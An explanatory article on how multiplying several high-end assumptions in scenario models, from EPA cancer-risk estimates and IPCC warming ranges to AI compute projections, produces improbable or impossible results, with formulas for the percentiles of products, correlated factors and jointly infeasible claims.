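# Combining optimistic assumptions in scenario models and detecting impossible results

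## Scenario models, upper bounds and impossible combinations

A scenario model calculates a possible future from a set of assumptions. The analyst picks a value for each parameter, such as how fast spending on computer chips will grow, and the model calculates the result, such as an amount of computing power, a temperature or a bank's losses. Climate scientists, energy planners, bank supervisors and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) all use such models. An analyst who wants to know how high the result could go will often set several parameters near the top of their ranges at once. Each value may be defensible alone, but the combination may be extremely unlikely or even jointly infeasible, meaning that the values cannot all hold at once.

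### Why analysts build high, middle and low cases

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, define scenarios as "plausible alternative descriptions of how the future may develop", based on a coherent set of assumptions. They designed seven emission scenarios for the next international round of climate simulations. Each simulation takes so much computing time that climate centres can run only a few, so this small set has to cover the range of plausible futures. The high scenarios explore the risks if climate policy fails, the middle ones follow current policy, and the low ones show what the Paris temperature goals would require.

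Van Vuuren's group gives no probabilities. Emissions in its top scenario are "as high as plausible", meaning that their likelihood is not negligible, which the group calls a subjective judgement. That judgement can change over time. The group now considers the highest scenario of the previous round implausible because of trends in the cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions.

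AI forecasters have adopted the three-case layout. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses it in its 2025 projection, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* The most expensive computing cluster of 2030 costs $30 billion in the conservative case, $200 billion in the median case and about $1 trillion in the aggressive case.

### Products and compound growth

In those cases, training compute is the product of three factors. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

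training compute (FLOP) = hardware spending ($) × price-performance (FLOP/s per $) × length of the run (s)

A $10 billion cluster that delivers 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, roughly what Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip imply, would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days (8.6 million seconds). This result is the product of the cluster's cost, its FLOP/s per dollar and its running time in seconds. A model that multiplies factors in this way is called a multiplicative model. An extra order of magnitude (a factor of ten) in any factor adds an order of magnitude to the result, because the logarithms of the factors add.

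Growth rates multiply in the same way. In the median case, spending grows about 3x a year, price-performance 1.3x and the length of training runs 1.13x. Together, these make training compute grow 4.4x a year, close to the historical trend of 4.6x.

Annual growth compounds, so a quantity that grows by a factor of *g* each year grows by a factor of *g* to the power *n* over *n* years. At 2.5x a year, it grows 6.25x in two years, about 98x in five and about 9,500x in ten, or roughly four orders of magnitude. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2.5x a year as the growth rate for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter since 2024.

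Small differences in the annual rate therefore become large differences in total growth. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put growth at 3.3x a year since 2022, but for total installed capacity rather than new sales. Ten years at that pace gives about 150,000x, sixteen times as much. The number of years matters just as much as the rate. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives two figures for how far the training compute of the largest models could grow by 2030, 125-fold in one place and roughly 3,000-fold in another. At 5x a year, 125-fold growth takes three years and 3,000-fold takes five.

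### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Forecasters separate training compute from inference compute, the operations used to run a trained model. The two can grow at different rates. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while the underlying chip capacity had grown 2.6x. Energy efficiency is measured in FLOP/J, the number of operations per joule.

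Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, scores higher than GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although it probably took less compute to train, as Bengio and colleagues note. Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that, over ten years, better algorithms added more than four orders of magnitude to effective compute and physical compute added seven, for a total of more than eleven.

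That sum has two problems. The first is that nobody has measured algorithmic progress well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about 3x a year, and Bengio and colleagues report that the evidence is consistent with anything from 2x to 6x. Over four years, the low rate gives 16x and the high rate about 1,300x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a more direct method, which looks for models that match older ones with less compute. This method gives anything from 2x to 400x a year, and the paper describes it as quite unreliable. The paper also shows how annual rates can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and reached similar performance with about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that gain would imply a 244-million-fold improvement in a year.

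The other difficulty is that the two factors are dependent, meaning that the value of one uncertain parameter changes the probabilities for the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which improvements that work equally well at every scale account for only about a tenth of the total gain. Most of the rest depends on training at large scale. A scenario that combines slow growth in compute with the historical rate of algorithmic progress would need some reason why that rate would continue when compute grows slowly.

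### Four things called an "upper bound"

In a scenario model, an upper bound is the highest value the analyst allows for a parameter. Analysts arrive at that value in at least four ways and seldom say which one they used. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this problem in about 1991, when its offices described people's exposure to pollution with different measures and did not always make clear which one they meant. Its guidance distinguished a "high end" estimate, above about the 90th percentile of the real population, from a "worst case scenario", the combination of conditions with the highest conceivable risk.

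A high percentile is a value that the quantity has a stated probability of exceeding, such as one in ten for the 90th percentile. A continued trend has no stated probability, and the actual value can as easily turn out above it as below it. The trend also depends on which period the analyst picks. Sales of AI computing power have grown 2.5x a year since 2024, for example, but Epoch AI estimates the rate for 2023 at roughly 6x.

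An announced target, such as the $500 billion that OpenAI has said it plans to spend on computing infrastructure, is a statement of intent that the company may fall short of or exceed. Only a physical maximum is a strict upper bound. For example, a chip cannot exceed 100% of its peak rate. Epoch AI assumes that training runs achieve 20–60% of that rate, so better use of the same chips could increase their output at most fivefold from the low end of that range and less than twofold from the high end.

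Even a single parameter can have two kinds of bound. Epoch AI's 90th-percentile projection for the length of training runs starts with the historical growth rate of 31% a year and levels off at about nine months, beyond which longer runs would no longer be worth their cost. At 31% a year, run length would increase from 100 days to nine months in under four years. From then on, the economic cap is the binding constraint, the limit that is reached first and so determines the result.

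Suppose someone builds a single high case for 2030 from these materials. It combines the aggressive scenario's $1 trillion cluster, chip performance growth at the top of its confidence interval (1.6x a year), flat chip prices and nine-month training runs. The largest training run is then about twenty times the size of the median case. That figure is hard to interpret because only some of the inputs were percentiles. It isn't a 90th percentile, an extrapolation or a maximum, so a reader can't tell whether to plan for it or ignore it. Epoch AI avoids this problem by treating chip performance and run length as probability distributions inside every scenario.

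### Improbable and impossible results

In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, raised the top of its range for warming over the century from 3.5 °C to 5.8 °C. The change involved little new science. According to *Scenarios, probability and possible futures* (Ha-Duong, 2006), the new figure appears to come from combining a new high-emissions scenario with the old high value for climate sensitivity, the amount of warming that a given rise in greenhouse gases causes. Two groups soon estimated probabilities for the same warming, and the tops of their 90% ranges were 4.5 °C and 4.9 °C. On those estimates 5.8 °C was very improbable, though nothing in physics or arithmetic ruled it out.

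Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single AI company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. A forecaster could give one company 40%, but giving three companies 40% each in the same year would allot 120% of the chips, which is impossible even though each input lies inside its range.

How improbable a combination of assumptions is depends on the distributions of the inputs and the dependence between them, so new data can change the result. One contradiction is enough to show that a combination is impossible, without estimating any probabilities, and it can be removed only by changing at least one assumption. The next section explains how to calculate the percentile of a product.

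A low probability is not always an objection to a scenario. Adam Kahane of the oil company Shell, whom Ha-Duong quotes, pointed out that any exactly described scenario has an infinitesimal chance of coming true because so many variations are possible. The useful quantity is the probability of a result at least as high as the scenario's.

Many real cases lie between these examples. When Epoch AI added up the electricity that its draft scenarios implied, the totals for 2030 looked unreasonably high, so it halved the largest cluster in the aggressive case from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. The revised case still needs about 700 gigawatts for training alone, roughly the highest published forecast for all AI worldwide, and $13 trillion of hardware, more than a tenth of the world's annual output. Epoch AI calls this case "plausible but unlikely", which seems fair. Whether the draft was impossible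 or only less likely depends on what kind of limit applied to it.

### Hard and soft constraints

Political philosophers have a vocabulary for this, which Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, introduced for judging reforms and Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, restated and defended. Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, make an outcome impossible. Soft constraints are economic, institutional or cultural. They make an outcome less likely, and effort can move them. Applied to scenario models, the distinction sorts the common limits like this:

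| Kind of limit | Example | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and accounting | Shares of one chip stock cannot add up to more than 100% | Hard |
| Physical law | A data centre cannot use more energy than reaches it | Hard |
| Finite stock | Human-written text on the public internet | Hard for a fixed date and definition, soft where substitutes exist |
| Rate of expansion | A chip factory takes three to five years to build | Close to hard within a year or two, soft over a decade |
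| Money and institutions | Investment budgets, permits, regulation | Soft |

The middle rows are hard to label as simply possible or impossible because the answer depends on how much time is allowed. Silva gives the example of a person who knows no Portuguese, who cannot be fluent today but may be after some years of study. Similarly, no budget will produce chips next spring from a factory that nobody has begun to build.

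Money is usually a softer limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at five large technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow. Companies in that position can still borrow. But Epoch AI has also noted that AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, so a faster build-out of compute would require "dramatic economic changes". Modelers may assume such changes in a scenario, as long as they state the assumption.

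The philosopher David Wiens objects that the distinction between hard and soft limits is mistaken, because money and institutions are also finite and therefore impose hard limits. Silva replies that those particular limits were always hard, and that many soft ones remain. This seems right, and it means that the analyst has to classify each limit separately instead of treating every economic limit as soft.

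Wiens also points out that two outcomes may each be achievable with the resources at hand but not achievable together. Silva would leave that question to a later stage, since a person can find out whether they can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday without checking whether they could also cook every other dish they like. This approach is sensible for a single plan, but it does not help with a scenario model, which combines all its values in the same future.

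### Stress tests and forecasts

How much this matters depends on what the scenario is for. A forecast states what its author expects, ideally with probabilities. A stress test estimates how something would hold up under deliberately severe conditions. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, tests 32 large banks against a hypothetical global recession in which US unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, and it states that its scenarios "are not forecasts". Objecting that such a recession is unlikely would miss the point. Likewise, under the EPA guidance, the answer to a "what if" question conveys only that a certain risk follows if certain conditions hold.

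However, a severe scenario still has to be consistent. The same guidance warns assessors against combining values that do not fit together, such as a low body weight with a high intake of food or water. Similarly, if a bank is tested against a recession whose conditions contradict each other, passing the test does not show that the bank could withstand a recession that could actually occur.

A combination that may never occur has one legitimate use, which the EPA calls a bounding estimate. The assessor deliberately overstates the exposure to show that the risk is no greater than some figure. Setting every variable to its maximum works because, according to the agency, this almost always gives a result above anything in the actual population. If even that result is harmless, the assessor can stop. Otherwise the calculation is inconclusive, and the assessor still has to find a realistic high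 value.

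## How likely a product of high estimates is

In the 1980s, critics of US environmental regulation argued that agencies' ordinary estimates of cancer risk had in effect become bounding estimates, without anyone deciding that they should. Agencies multiplied several quantities, such as a pollutant's concentration, its potency and the number of people exposed to it, and chose a cautiously high value for each. The same arithmetic applies to any model that multiplies several high estimates, including projections of computing power.

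### Compounded conservatism

*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) is an early account of the problem. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, an assessor who sets each one to twice its expected value gets 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk. The paper also describes an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which the analysts had to extrapolate from animals to people. They considered two options at each of three steps: data from rats or from mice, a linear or a nonlinear relation between dose and risk, and scaling by body weight or by surface area. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest, or a factor of about 33 per choice. Scientists could not yet determine which set of assumptions was best, but standard procedure was to take the most cautious option at every step.

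Risk assessors call this effect compounded conservatism, where "conservative" means erring towards a high estimate of the risk. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) explains that multiplying several independent inputs, each set at the same high percentile, gives a product at a still higher percentile. The gap between the two percentiles depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen.

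Much of the argument concerned Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. The EPA had decided that, after a clean-up, no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a cancer risk above its goal. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, objected that the agency's guidance prescribed methods and input values that compounded cautious assumptions, so clean-ups had to achieve far more protection than the goal required. Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, measured the effect across 141 sites. The EPA's cautious values gave risk estimates 27 times as high as mean values did, as would happen if three inputs multiplied together were each set at three times their mean. With mean values, over 40% of the sites that required a clean-up would have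 moved into the range where the EPA has discretion.

A ratio of 27 measures the size of an overstatement but not its probability. Calculating the probability requires a distribution for each input.

### The formula for independent factors

The usual choice is the lognormal distribution, which describes a positive quantity whose logarithm follows the normal bell curve. It suits quantities that are uncertain by a factor, such as "ten, give or take a factor of two". Let the logarithm of factor *i* have mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, here called its spread. A standard score *z* is a number of standard deviations above the mean, and the 95th percentile has *z* = 1.645. The calculation then takes four steps:

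1. The logarithm of each factor's high value is μᵢ + *z*σᵢ.
2. Multiplying the high values adds their logarithms, which gives Σμᵢ + *z*Σσᵢ.
3. The logarithm of the actual product is also normal, with mean Σμᵢ. If the factors are independent, their variances add, so its standard deviation is √Σσᵢ².
4. The product of the high values therefore lies at the standard score

*z*′ = *z* · Σσᵢ / √(Σσᵢ²)

The numerator is the full sum of the spreads because the analyst pushes every factor in the same direction. The denominator is smaller because independent factors partly cancel when some come out high and others low.

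If all *n* factors have the same spread, the fraction reduces to √*n*. The table shows the result of setting every factor at its 95th percentile. Its last column gives the percentile to use for each factor to get the 95th percentile of the product.

| Factors | Percentile of the product | Chance of a higher product | Chance that every factor exceeds its 95th percentile | Input percentile that gives a 95th-percentile product |
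|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0th | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 | 88th |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 1 in 8,000 | 83rd |
| 4 | 99.95th | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 160,000 | 79th |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3.2 million | 77th |

The third and fourth columns are easy to confuse. Some critics of the EPA reasoned that if each of five inputs has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that the estimate is too low is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. Finkel, in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), called this an "appealing short-cut that borders on an exercise in sleight-of-hand". The calculation counts only the cases in which all five inputs are too low. The true product can also exceed the estimate when one input is far above its 95th percentile and the others are below theirs.

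Finkel calculated that three 95th percentiles multiply to the 99.8th, which agrees with the table. The result doesn't depend on how broad the three distributions are, provided they are equally broad. Finkel compared it with the critics' figure for five factors, which exaggerates the critics' error. For three factors, their shortcut gives 1 in 8,000 when the right answer is about 1 in 460, so it is wrong by a factor of 17, compared with nearly 400 for five factors. The product of high values is very improbable by either calculation, but someone planning for a one-in-a-thousand event would ignore the three-factor case if they used the critics' arithmetic and prepare for it if they used Finkel's.

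The formula also handles unequal spreads. For illustration, suppose the three factors of training compute are independent and lognormal, with 95th percentiles at 5 times the median for hardware spending, 1.5 times for price-performance and 2 times for the length of the run. The product of the three high values is 15 times the median. Taking the logarithms of the three ratios, squaring them, adding the squares, taking the square root and converting back gives the product's actual 95th percentile, which is about 6 times the median. Fifteen times the median is at about the 99.3rd percentile, so a reader who took it for a one-in-twenty case would overstate the chance of reaching it by a factor of about seven.

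Multiplying low estimates exaggerates the low end of a range in the same way. Grilo (2024), in *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations*, considers three independent lognormal factors, each with a 95th percentile 100 times its 5th. The product of the three high values is a million times the product of the three low values, but the 95th percentile of the product is only about 2,900 (100 to the power √3) times its 5th. A report that builds its "low" and "high" cases from all-low and all-high inputs will therefore make the future look much more uncertain than its inputs imply.

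The high case also depends on how finely the analyst divides the model. For example, an estimate of algorithmic efficiency might have a 95th percentile ten times its median. If the analyst splits it into four independent factors with equal spreads and the same total uncertainty, the 95th percentile of each factor is √10, or about 3.2, times its median, and the four high values multiply to 100 times the overall median. The high case has grown tenfold although the uncertainty has not changed. Two models of the same quantity can therefore produce "high" scenarios of very different likelihood just because one has more factors.

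### When the effect is small

*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compared two measures of how conservatism compounds, first for products of lognormal variables and then for five published simulations. The compounding was dramatic in some cases and less so in others.

The fraction Σσ / √Σσ² in the formula reaches its maximum of √*n* when all the spreads are equal, and falls towards 1 when one spread is much larger than the rest. With three factors whose spreads are in the ratio 10 : 1 : 1, it is only 1.19, and three 95th percentiles multiply to about the 97.5th. Setting the two narrow factors high hardly changes the result, so the number of optimistic assumptions is a poor guide to how extreme a scenario is.

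*Quantitative Uncertainty Analysis of Superfund Residential Risk Pathway Models* (Dawoud and Purucker, 1996) tested the EPA's default inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for all the inputs many times and collects the results. For seven routes of exposure to contaminated groundwater, the estimate from the defaults was 0.9 to 1.8 times the simulated 95th percentile. In each route, a single input accounted for 53% to 92% of the variation.

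One of these routes is drinking the water. The dose of a carcinogen depends on how many years a person lives at the site, how much water they drink, how many days a year they are at home and how much they weigh. In the distributions Dawoud and Purucker used, the EPA's default of 30 years is at about the 93rd percentile, two litres a day at about the 88th and 350 days a year at about the 94th. The default weight of 70 kg is only mildly cautious, since about 30% of adults weigh less. When the inputs are at different percentiles, the numerator of the formula becomes Σ*z*ᵢσᵢ. Treating all four inputs as roughly lognormal puts the estimate at about the 98th percentile, or 1.6 times the 95th-percentile dose. The simulation gave the same ratio. Four cautious inputs raised the estimate little more than one would have, because the length of residence alone accounted for 77% of the variation.

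Their worst case, adults who swallow contaminated soil, has a different explanation. The default estimate was 7.2 times the simulated 95th percentile and above every simulated value. The EPA assumed that an adult swallows 100 mg of soil a day, all of it contaminated, while the simulation assumed at most 50 mg, with at most half of it contaminated. Together, the two defaults gave an intake of contaminated soil four times the simulation's maximum, even without any compounding of percentiles. Whether the EPA or the simulation was more realistic depends on the evidence for those two ranges, not on how the inputs are combined.

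### The size of the overshoot, and the mean

Cullen's first measure is the percentile at which the product of high inputs falls. The second is a ratio, *F*, which divides that product by the true value at the intended percentile. If the factors have equal spreads, widening them all equally raises *F* but leaves the percentile unchanged. Suppose three independent factors have 95th percentiles at twice their medians. Multiplying those percentiles gives 8 times the median of the product, whose true 95th percentile is only 3.3 times its median, so *F* is 2.4. If the 95th percentiles are ten times the medians, the corresponding multiples are 1,000 and 54, so *F* is about 19. Both overestimates lie at the 99.8th percentile.

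Finkel also defends high estimates by pointing out that a few enormous values pull the mean of a very broad lognormal distribution far above its median. If each of three factors is uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction, the mean of their product is about four times the product's 95th percentile. Multiplying the three 90th percentiles gives a value at the product's 98.7th percentile, but this is only about two and a half times the mean. A regulator who cares about the expected number of deaths could reasonably prefer this value to one that looks more moderate.

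That argument depends on how broad the distributions are. If each factor's 95th percentile is only twice its median, the mean of the product lies at about the 64th percentile and does not justify an estimate at the 99.8th. Nichols and Zeckhauser's calculation holds for distributions of any breadth or shape, because the expected values of independent factors multiply exactly. Five factors, each set at twice its expected value, give 32 times the expected product.

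### Correlated factors

All of this assumes independence. If the factors are correlated, only the denominator of the formula changes:

*z*′ = *z* · Σσᵢ / √(σᵀRσ)

Here σ is the list of spreads written as a column, σᵀ is the same list as a row, and R is the table of correlations between the logarithms of the factors. σᵀRσ equals the sum of the squared spreads plus 2ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ for every pair of factors, where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between them. Positive correlations make the true product more variable, so a given high value becomes less extreme, and negative correlations have the opposite effect.

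For *n* factors with equal spreads and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the formula becomes *z*′ = *z*√(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)). This table shows the results for three factors, each at its 95th percentile.

| Correlation between each pair | Percentile of the product | Chance of a higher product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 |
| 0.8 | 96th | 1 in 26 |
| 0.5 | 97.8th | 1 in 45 |
| 0 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 |
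| −0.2 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 |
| −0.4 | Far above the 99.99th | About 1 in 10 billion |
| −0.5 | Out of reach | None |

The top row shows comonotonic, or perfect, dependence. Variables are comonotonic if they all rise and fall with a single underlying quantity, so whenever one is at its 95th percentile, all the others are too. *Bounds for Right Tails of Deterministic and Stochastic Sums of Random Variables*, by Darkiewicz, Deelstra and colleagues, uses the rule that a percentile of a comonotonic sum is the sum of the same percentiles of its parts. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the product of the variables' 95th percentiles is exactly the 95th percentile of their product. The rule does not require lognormal distributions. An analyst who multiplies high percentiles and labels the result with the same percentile has therefore assumed perfect dependence, probably without noticing.

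A moderate positive correlation between factors removes much of the compounding. At a correlation of 0.5, the product of equally uncertain factors, each at its 95th percentile, is no higher than the 99th percentile, however many factors there are, because the uncertainty they share does not cancel out. In the training compute example, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair raises the true 95th percentile from 6 to 10 times the median. The product of the three high values, at 15 times the median, falls from the 99.3rd percentile to the 97.4th.

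Several weak negative correlations can together have the same effect as a hard constraint. Three factors with a pairwise correlation of −0.2 behave like five independent ones. At −0.5, the lowest correlation that three factors can all have with one another, their logarithms always add up to the same total, so the product never varies and cannot exceed its median. With five factors, this happens at −0.25.

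The EPA's warning against pairing a low body weight with a high intake of food or water concerns a negative correlation between factors. The dose is divided by body weight, so if heavier people drink more, a high intake tends to be divided by a large weight. Dawoud and Purucker left correlations out of their simulation and said that including them would narrow the results. That is reasonable for intake and weight but not in general, because a positive correlation between two factors that are multiplied together widens the results.

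### When nobody knows the dependence

If the logarithms of the factors follow a joint normal distribution, the true 95th percentile of the product cannot be higher than the product of the factors' 95th percentiles. This is because no set of correlations can make the standard deviation of the product's logarithm larger than Σσ, its value under perfect dependence. An analyst who doesn't know how the factors are related can therefore treat perfect dependence as the worst case. With other distributions, the true 95th percentile can be higher than the product of the 95th percentiles.

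Suppose that chip efficiency and algorithmic efficiency each have a 4% chance of a breakthrough that improves them tenfold, and otherwise stay the same. The 95th percentile of each improvement factor is 1, meaning no change, because the chance of a breakthrough is below 5%. The product of the two 95th percentiles is therefore also 1. But the chance of at least one breakthrough is 7.8% if the two are independent and 8% if they never occur together, so in both cases the 95th percentile of the product is 10. An analyst who multiplied the two percentiles to get an upper bound would then be too low by a factor of ten. If the breakthroughs always occur together, the chance of any breakthrough is only 4%, and the 95th percentile of the product stays at 1.

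The same failure can occur with lognormal factors if they depend on each other in an unusual way. Suppose two factors with equal spreads are always in their top 5% together, but within that group the highest values of one occur with the lowest values of the other. Every combination in the group then has a product at least as high as the product of the two 97.5th percentiles. Since the group has a probability of 5%, that value is the 95th percentile of the product, and no other form of dependence can make it higher. If each factor's 95th percentile is ten times its median, the product of the 95th percentiles is 100 times the product of the medians, whereas the true 95th percentile of the product could be about 240 times the product of the medians.

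Insurers face this problem when they know the distribution of each loss but not how the losses move together. *A Practical Approach to Quantitative Model Risk Assessment* (Bernard, Kazzi and Vanduffel, 2023) reviews methods for bounding a high percentile of the total under every possible form of dependence. Exact formulas exist for some families of distributions, and the rearrangement algorithm, a numerical procedure, approximates the bounds for others. Partial knowledge of the dependence can tighten the bounds considerably, for example if the analyst can assume that some groups of losses are independent of each other. These results concern sums, but a forecaster can apply them to a product by taking the logarithms of its factors.

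A simpler rule always gives a safe upper bound on the 95th percentile of a product of *n* positive factors. It divides the 5% equally among the factors, so the bound is the product of their 97.5th percentiles for two factors, or of their 99th percentiles for five. The product can exceed this bound only if at least one factor exceeds its own percentile, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, the bound may be far too high. When the factors are independent and have equal spreads, multiplying their 95th percentiles already gives too high an estimate, and this rule raises it further.

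### Five likely claims that cannot all be true

A scenario can also be a list of claims, such as "the power plant will open on time", each with its own probability. The lowest possible probability that all of them are true follows from the Fréchet inequality:

P(all *n* claims are true) ≥ max(0, Σ*p*ᵢ − (*n* − 1))

The derivation starts from the probability that claim *i* is false, which is 1 − *p*ᵢ. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of these probabilities, *n* − Σ*p*ᵢ. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives the right-hand side, and the zero is included because a probability cannot be negative. The highest possible probability that all the claims are true is the probability of the least likely claim.

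For five claims that are each 80% likely, the probabilities sum to 4 and *n* − 1 is also 4, so the lower limit is zero. The probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, if the claims are independent, and 80% if they are perfectly dependent. The individual probabilities are consistent with anything from 0% to 80%, so they are not enough to determine whether the scenario is likely or impossible.

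The zero is not just a mathematical curiosity. Imagine five companies that each plan to open a data centre next year. Each data centre needs one large transformer, only four transformers will arrive in time, and the supplier draws lots to decide which company goes without. There are five equally likely worlds:

| World | Company A | Company B | Company C | Company D | Company E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
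| 1 | Delayed | Opens | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 2 | Opens | Delayed | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | Opens | Opens | Delayed | Opens | Opens |
| 4 | Opens | Opens | Opens | Delayed | Opens |
| 5 | Opens | Opens | Opens | Opens | Delayed |

Each company opens its data centre in four worlds out of five, so 80% is the correct probability for each one, but there is no world in which all five open. A scenario that adds up the five companies' plans because each is likely to succeed therefore describes an impossible outcome.

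An analyst would find the conflict only by considering all five claims together or by knowing about the shortage of transformers. Any two of the companies open together in three worlds out of five, and any four open together in one, so any smaller group of claims can be true together. The correlation between any two companies is −0.25, the lowest value possible for five equally correlated factors. An analyst who checked only pairs would see a slight tendency for one company's success to go with another's delay, and might well treat it as negligible.

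It takes more claims to create such a conflict when each has a higher probability. Five claims at 90% have at least a 50% chance of all being true, but ten can again be jointly impossible. In general, a set of claims can be jointly impossible once their chances of being false add up to 100%. At 95% each, that takes twenty claims, which is not many for a detailed scenario.

### Do optimistic factors share a cause?

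Someone defending a scenario with several high inputs can argue that the inputs share a cause. If investment in AI surges, for example, companies will buy more chips, chip designers will have more money for research, and laboratories will hire more people to improve their algorithms. If so, treating the inputs as independent underestimates the chance that they will all be high together.

Shared causes do have this effect. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) gives the example of two components in a nuclear plant that both lack the same washer because one newly hired worker assembled both. Multiplying the two failure probabilities would make the double fault look far rarer than it is. Finkel describes a similar problem in risk estimates. An assessor who overlooks a route by which a pollutant reaches people may underestimate both the average concentration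 and the number of people exposed, and ignoring that connection makes a high estimate look more cautious than it is.

The defence is stronger when the shared cause explains more of the uncertainty. Suppose investment accounts for half of the variance in the logarithm of each of three factors and the rest is independent. Any two factors then have a correlation of 0.5, and the product of all three 95th percentiles lies at the 97.8th percentile. For the product to lie at the 96th, investment would have to explain about 82% of the variance in every factor. That is a strong claim about algorithmic research, where results also depend on which ideas happen to work. Even if investment explained all of the variance, the scenario would still be at the 95th percentile, because a surge in investment large enough to produce the high values has only a one-in-twenty chance. A shared cause can therefore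 make a high scenario much less improbable, but not the expected outcome.

An increase in one factor can also reduce another. If chip supply cannot expand in time, for example, higher hardware spending raises chip prices, so each dollar buys less computing power. If supply is completely fixed, doubling the industry's spending halves the FLOP/s per dollar and leaves total computing power unchanged. A scenario that combines a very high budget with flat chip prices therefore depends on supply keeping up, which needs its own justification.

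A fixed budget has a similar effect within one company, since money spent on chips is not available for researchers. Suppose that physical compute is proportional to spending on chips, and that the algorithmic gain is proportional to spending on research. Each factor reaches its maximum only if it receives the whole budget. The product is largest when the company divides the money equally, and it is a quarter of the product of the two maxima. If the company divides the money equally among three such factors, the product is one twenty-seventh of the product of their maxima.

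The two effects can operate at once. Uncertainty about the size of the total budget makes the factors rise and fall together, while uncertainty about how the company will divide it makes them move in opposite directions. The shared-cause defence therefore holds only if the budget's size is the main uncertainty. That may well be true over a decade, but for next year, when the budget and the supply of chips are largely settled, substitution is the greater concern.

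There is evidence for both a positive and a negative correlation between physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. The experiments in the previous section suggest a positive one, because most of the gain from better algorithms depended on training at large scale. But a laboratory that is short of chips has a stronger reason to look for efficient methods than one with chips to spare. A forecaster who is unsure of the sign should calculate the result for both a positive and a negative value, because the difference can be large. With three equal factors, lowering the correlation from 0.5 to −0.2 reduces the chance of exceeding the high case from 1 in 45 to 1 in 8,500.

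The most direct way to use a shared cause is to include it in the model. The forecaster draws a level of investment at random and then draws each factor from a distribution that depends on that level, so the correlations follow from stated assumptions. The forecaster can also specify the correlations themselves, as Epoch AI does in a table for a model described in a later section. Once the distributions have been combined, the National Research Council suggests adjusting them for dependence and cutting off physically or logically impossible values. Discarding impossible combinations also creates new dependence between the remaining inputs, as the section on what to do with such combinations explains.

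## Accounting identities and double counting

An accounting identity is an equation that holds by definition. In a scenario model, the analyst can set all but one of the quantities in an identity, and the equation determines the last, just as a trip's distance and average speed determine how long it takes. Unlike correlations between factors, which have to be estimated from evidence, an identity holds in every possible future, so a scenario that breaks one is impossible.

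### Identities and growth rates

Three identities cover much of what a projection of AI compute contains:

training compute (FLOP) = chips × peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (s)

power (W) = chips × watts per chip × overhead

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Overhead is a data centre's total power, including cooling, divided by the power its chips use. The third equation is an approximation for dense transformers, which are language models that use all their parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to process every token (a word or part of a word). The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token and about four more when training adjusts the parameter. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for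 each token, so only those count in the equation.

For example, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is enough to train a dense model with 2 trillion parameters on about 29 trillion tokens. At 1,000 watts per chip and an overhead factor of 1.3, the cluster uses 130 megawatts.

The same equations link annual growth factors, except that the constant 6 drops out. This table applies the identities to an invented scenario.

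| Identity | Annual growth the analyst sets | Annual growth that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips 2x, speed 1.4x, time 1.1x, utilisation unchanged | Training compute 3.1x |
| Power | Chips 2x, watts per chip 1.2x, overhead unchanged | Power 2.4x |
| Parameters and tokens | Training compute 3.1x, tokens 2x | Parameters 1.5x |

The three equations contain ten different quantities, so the analyst can set seven and must calculate the other three.

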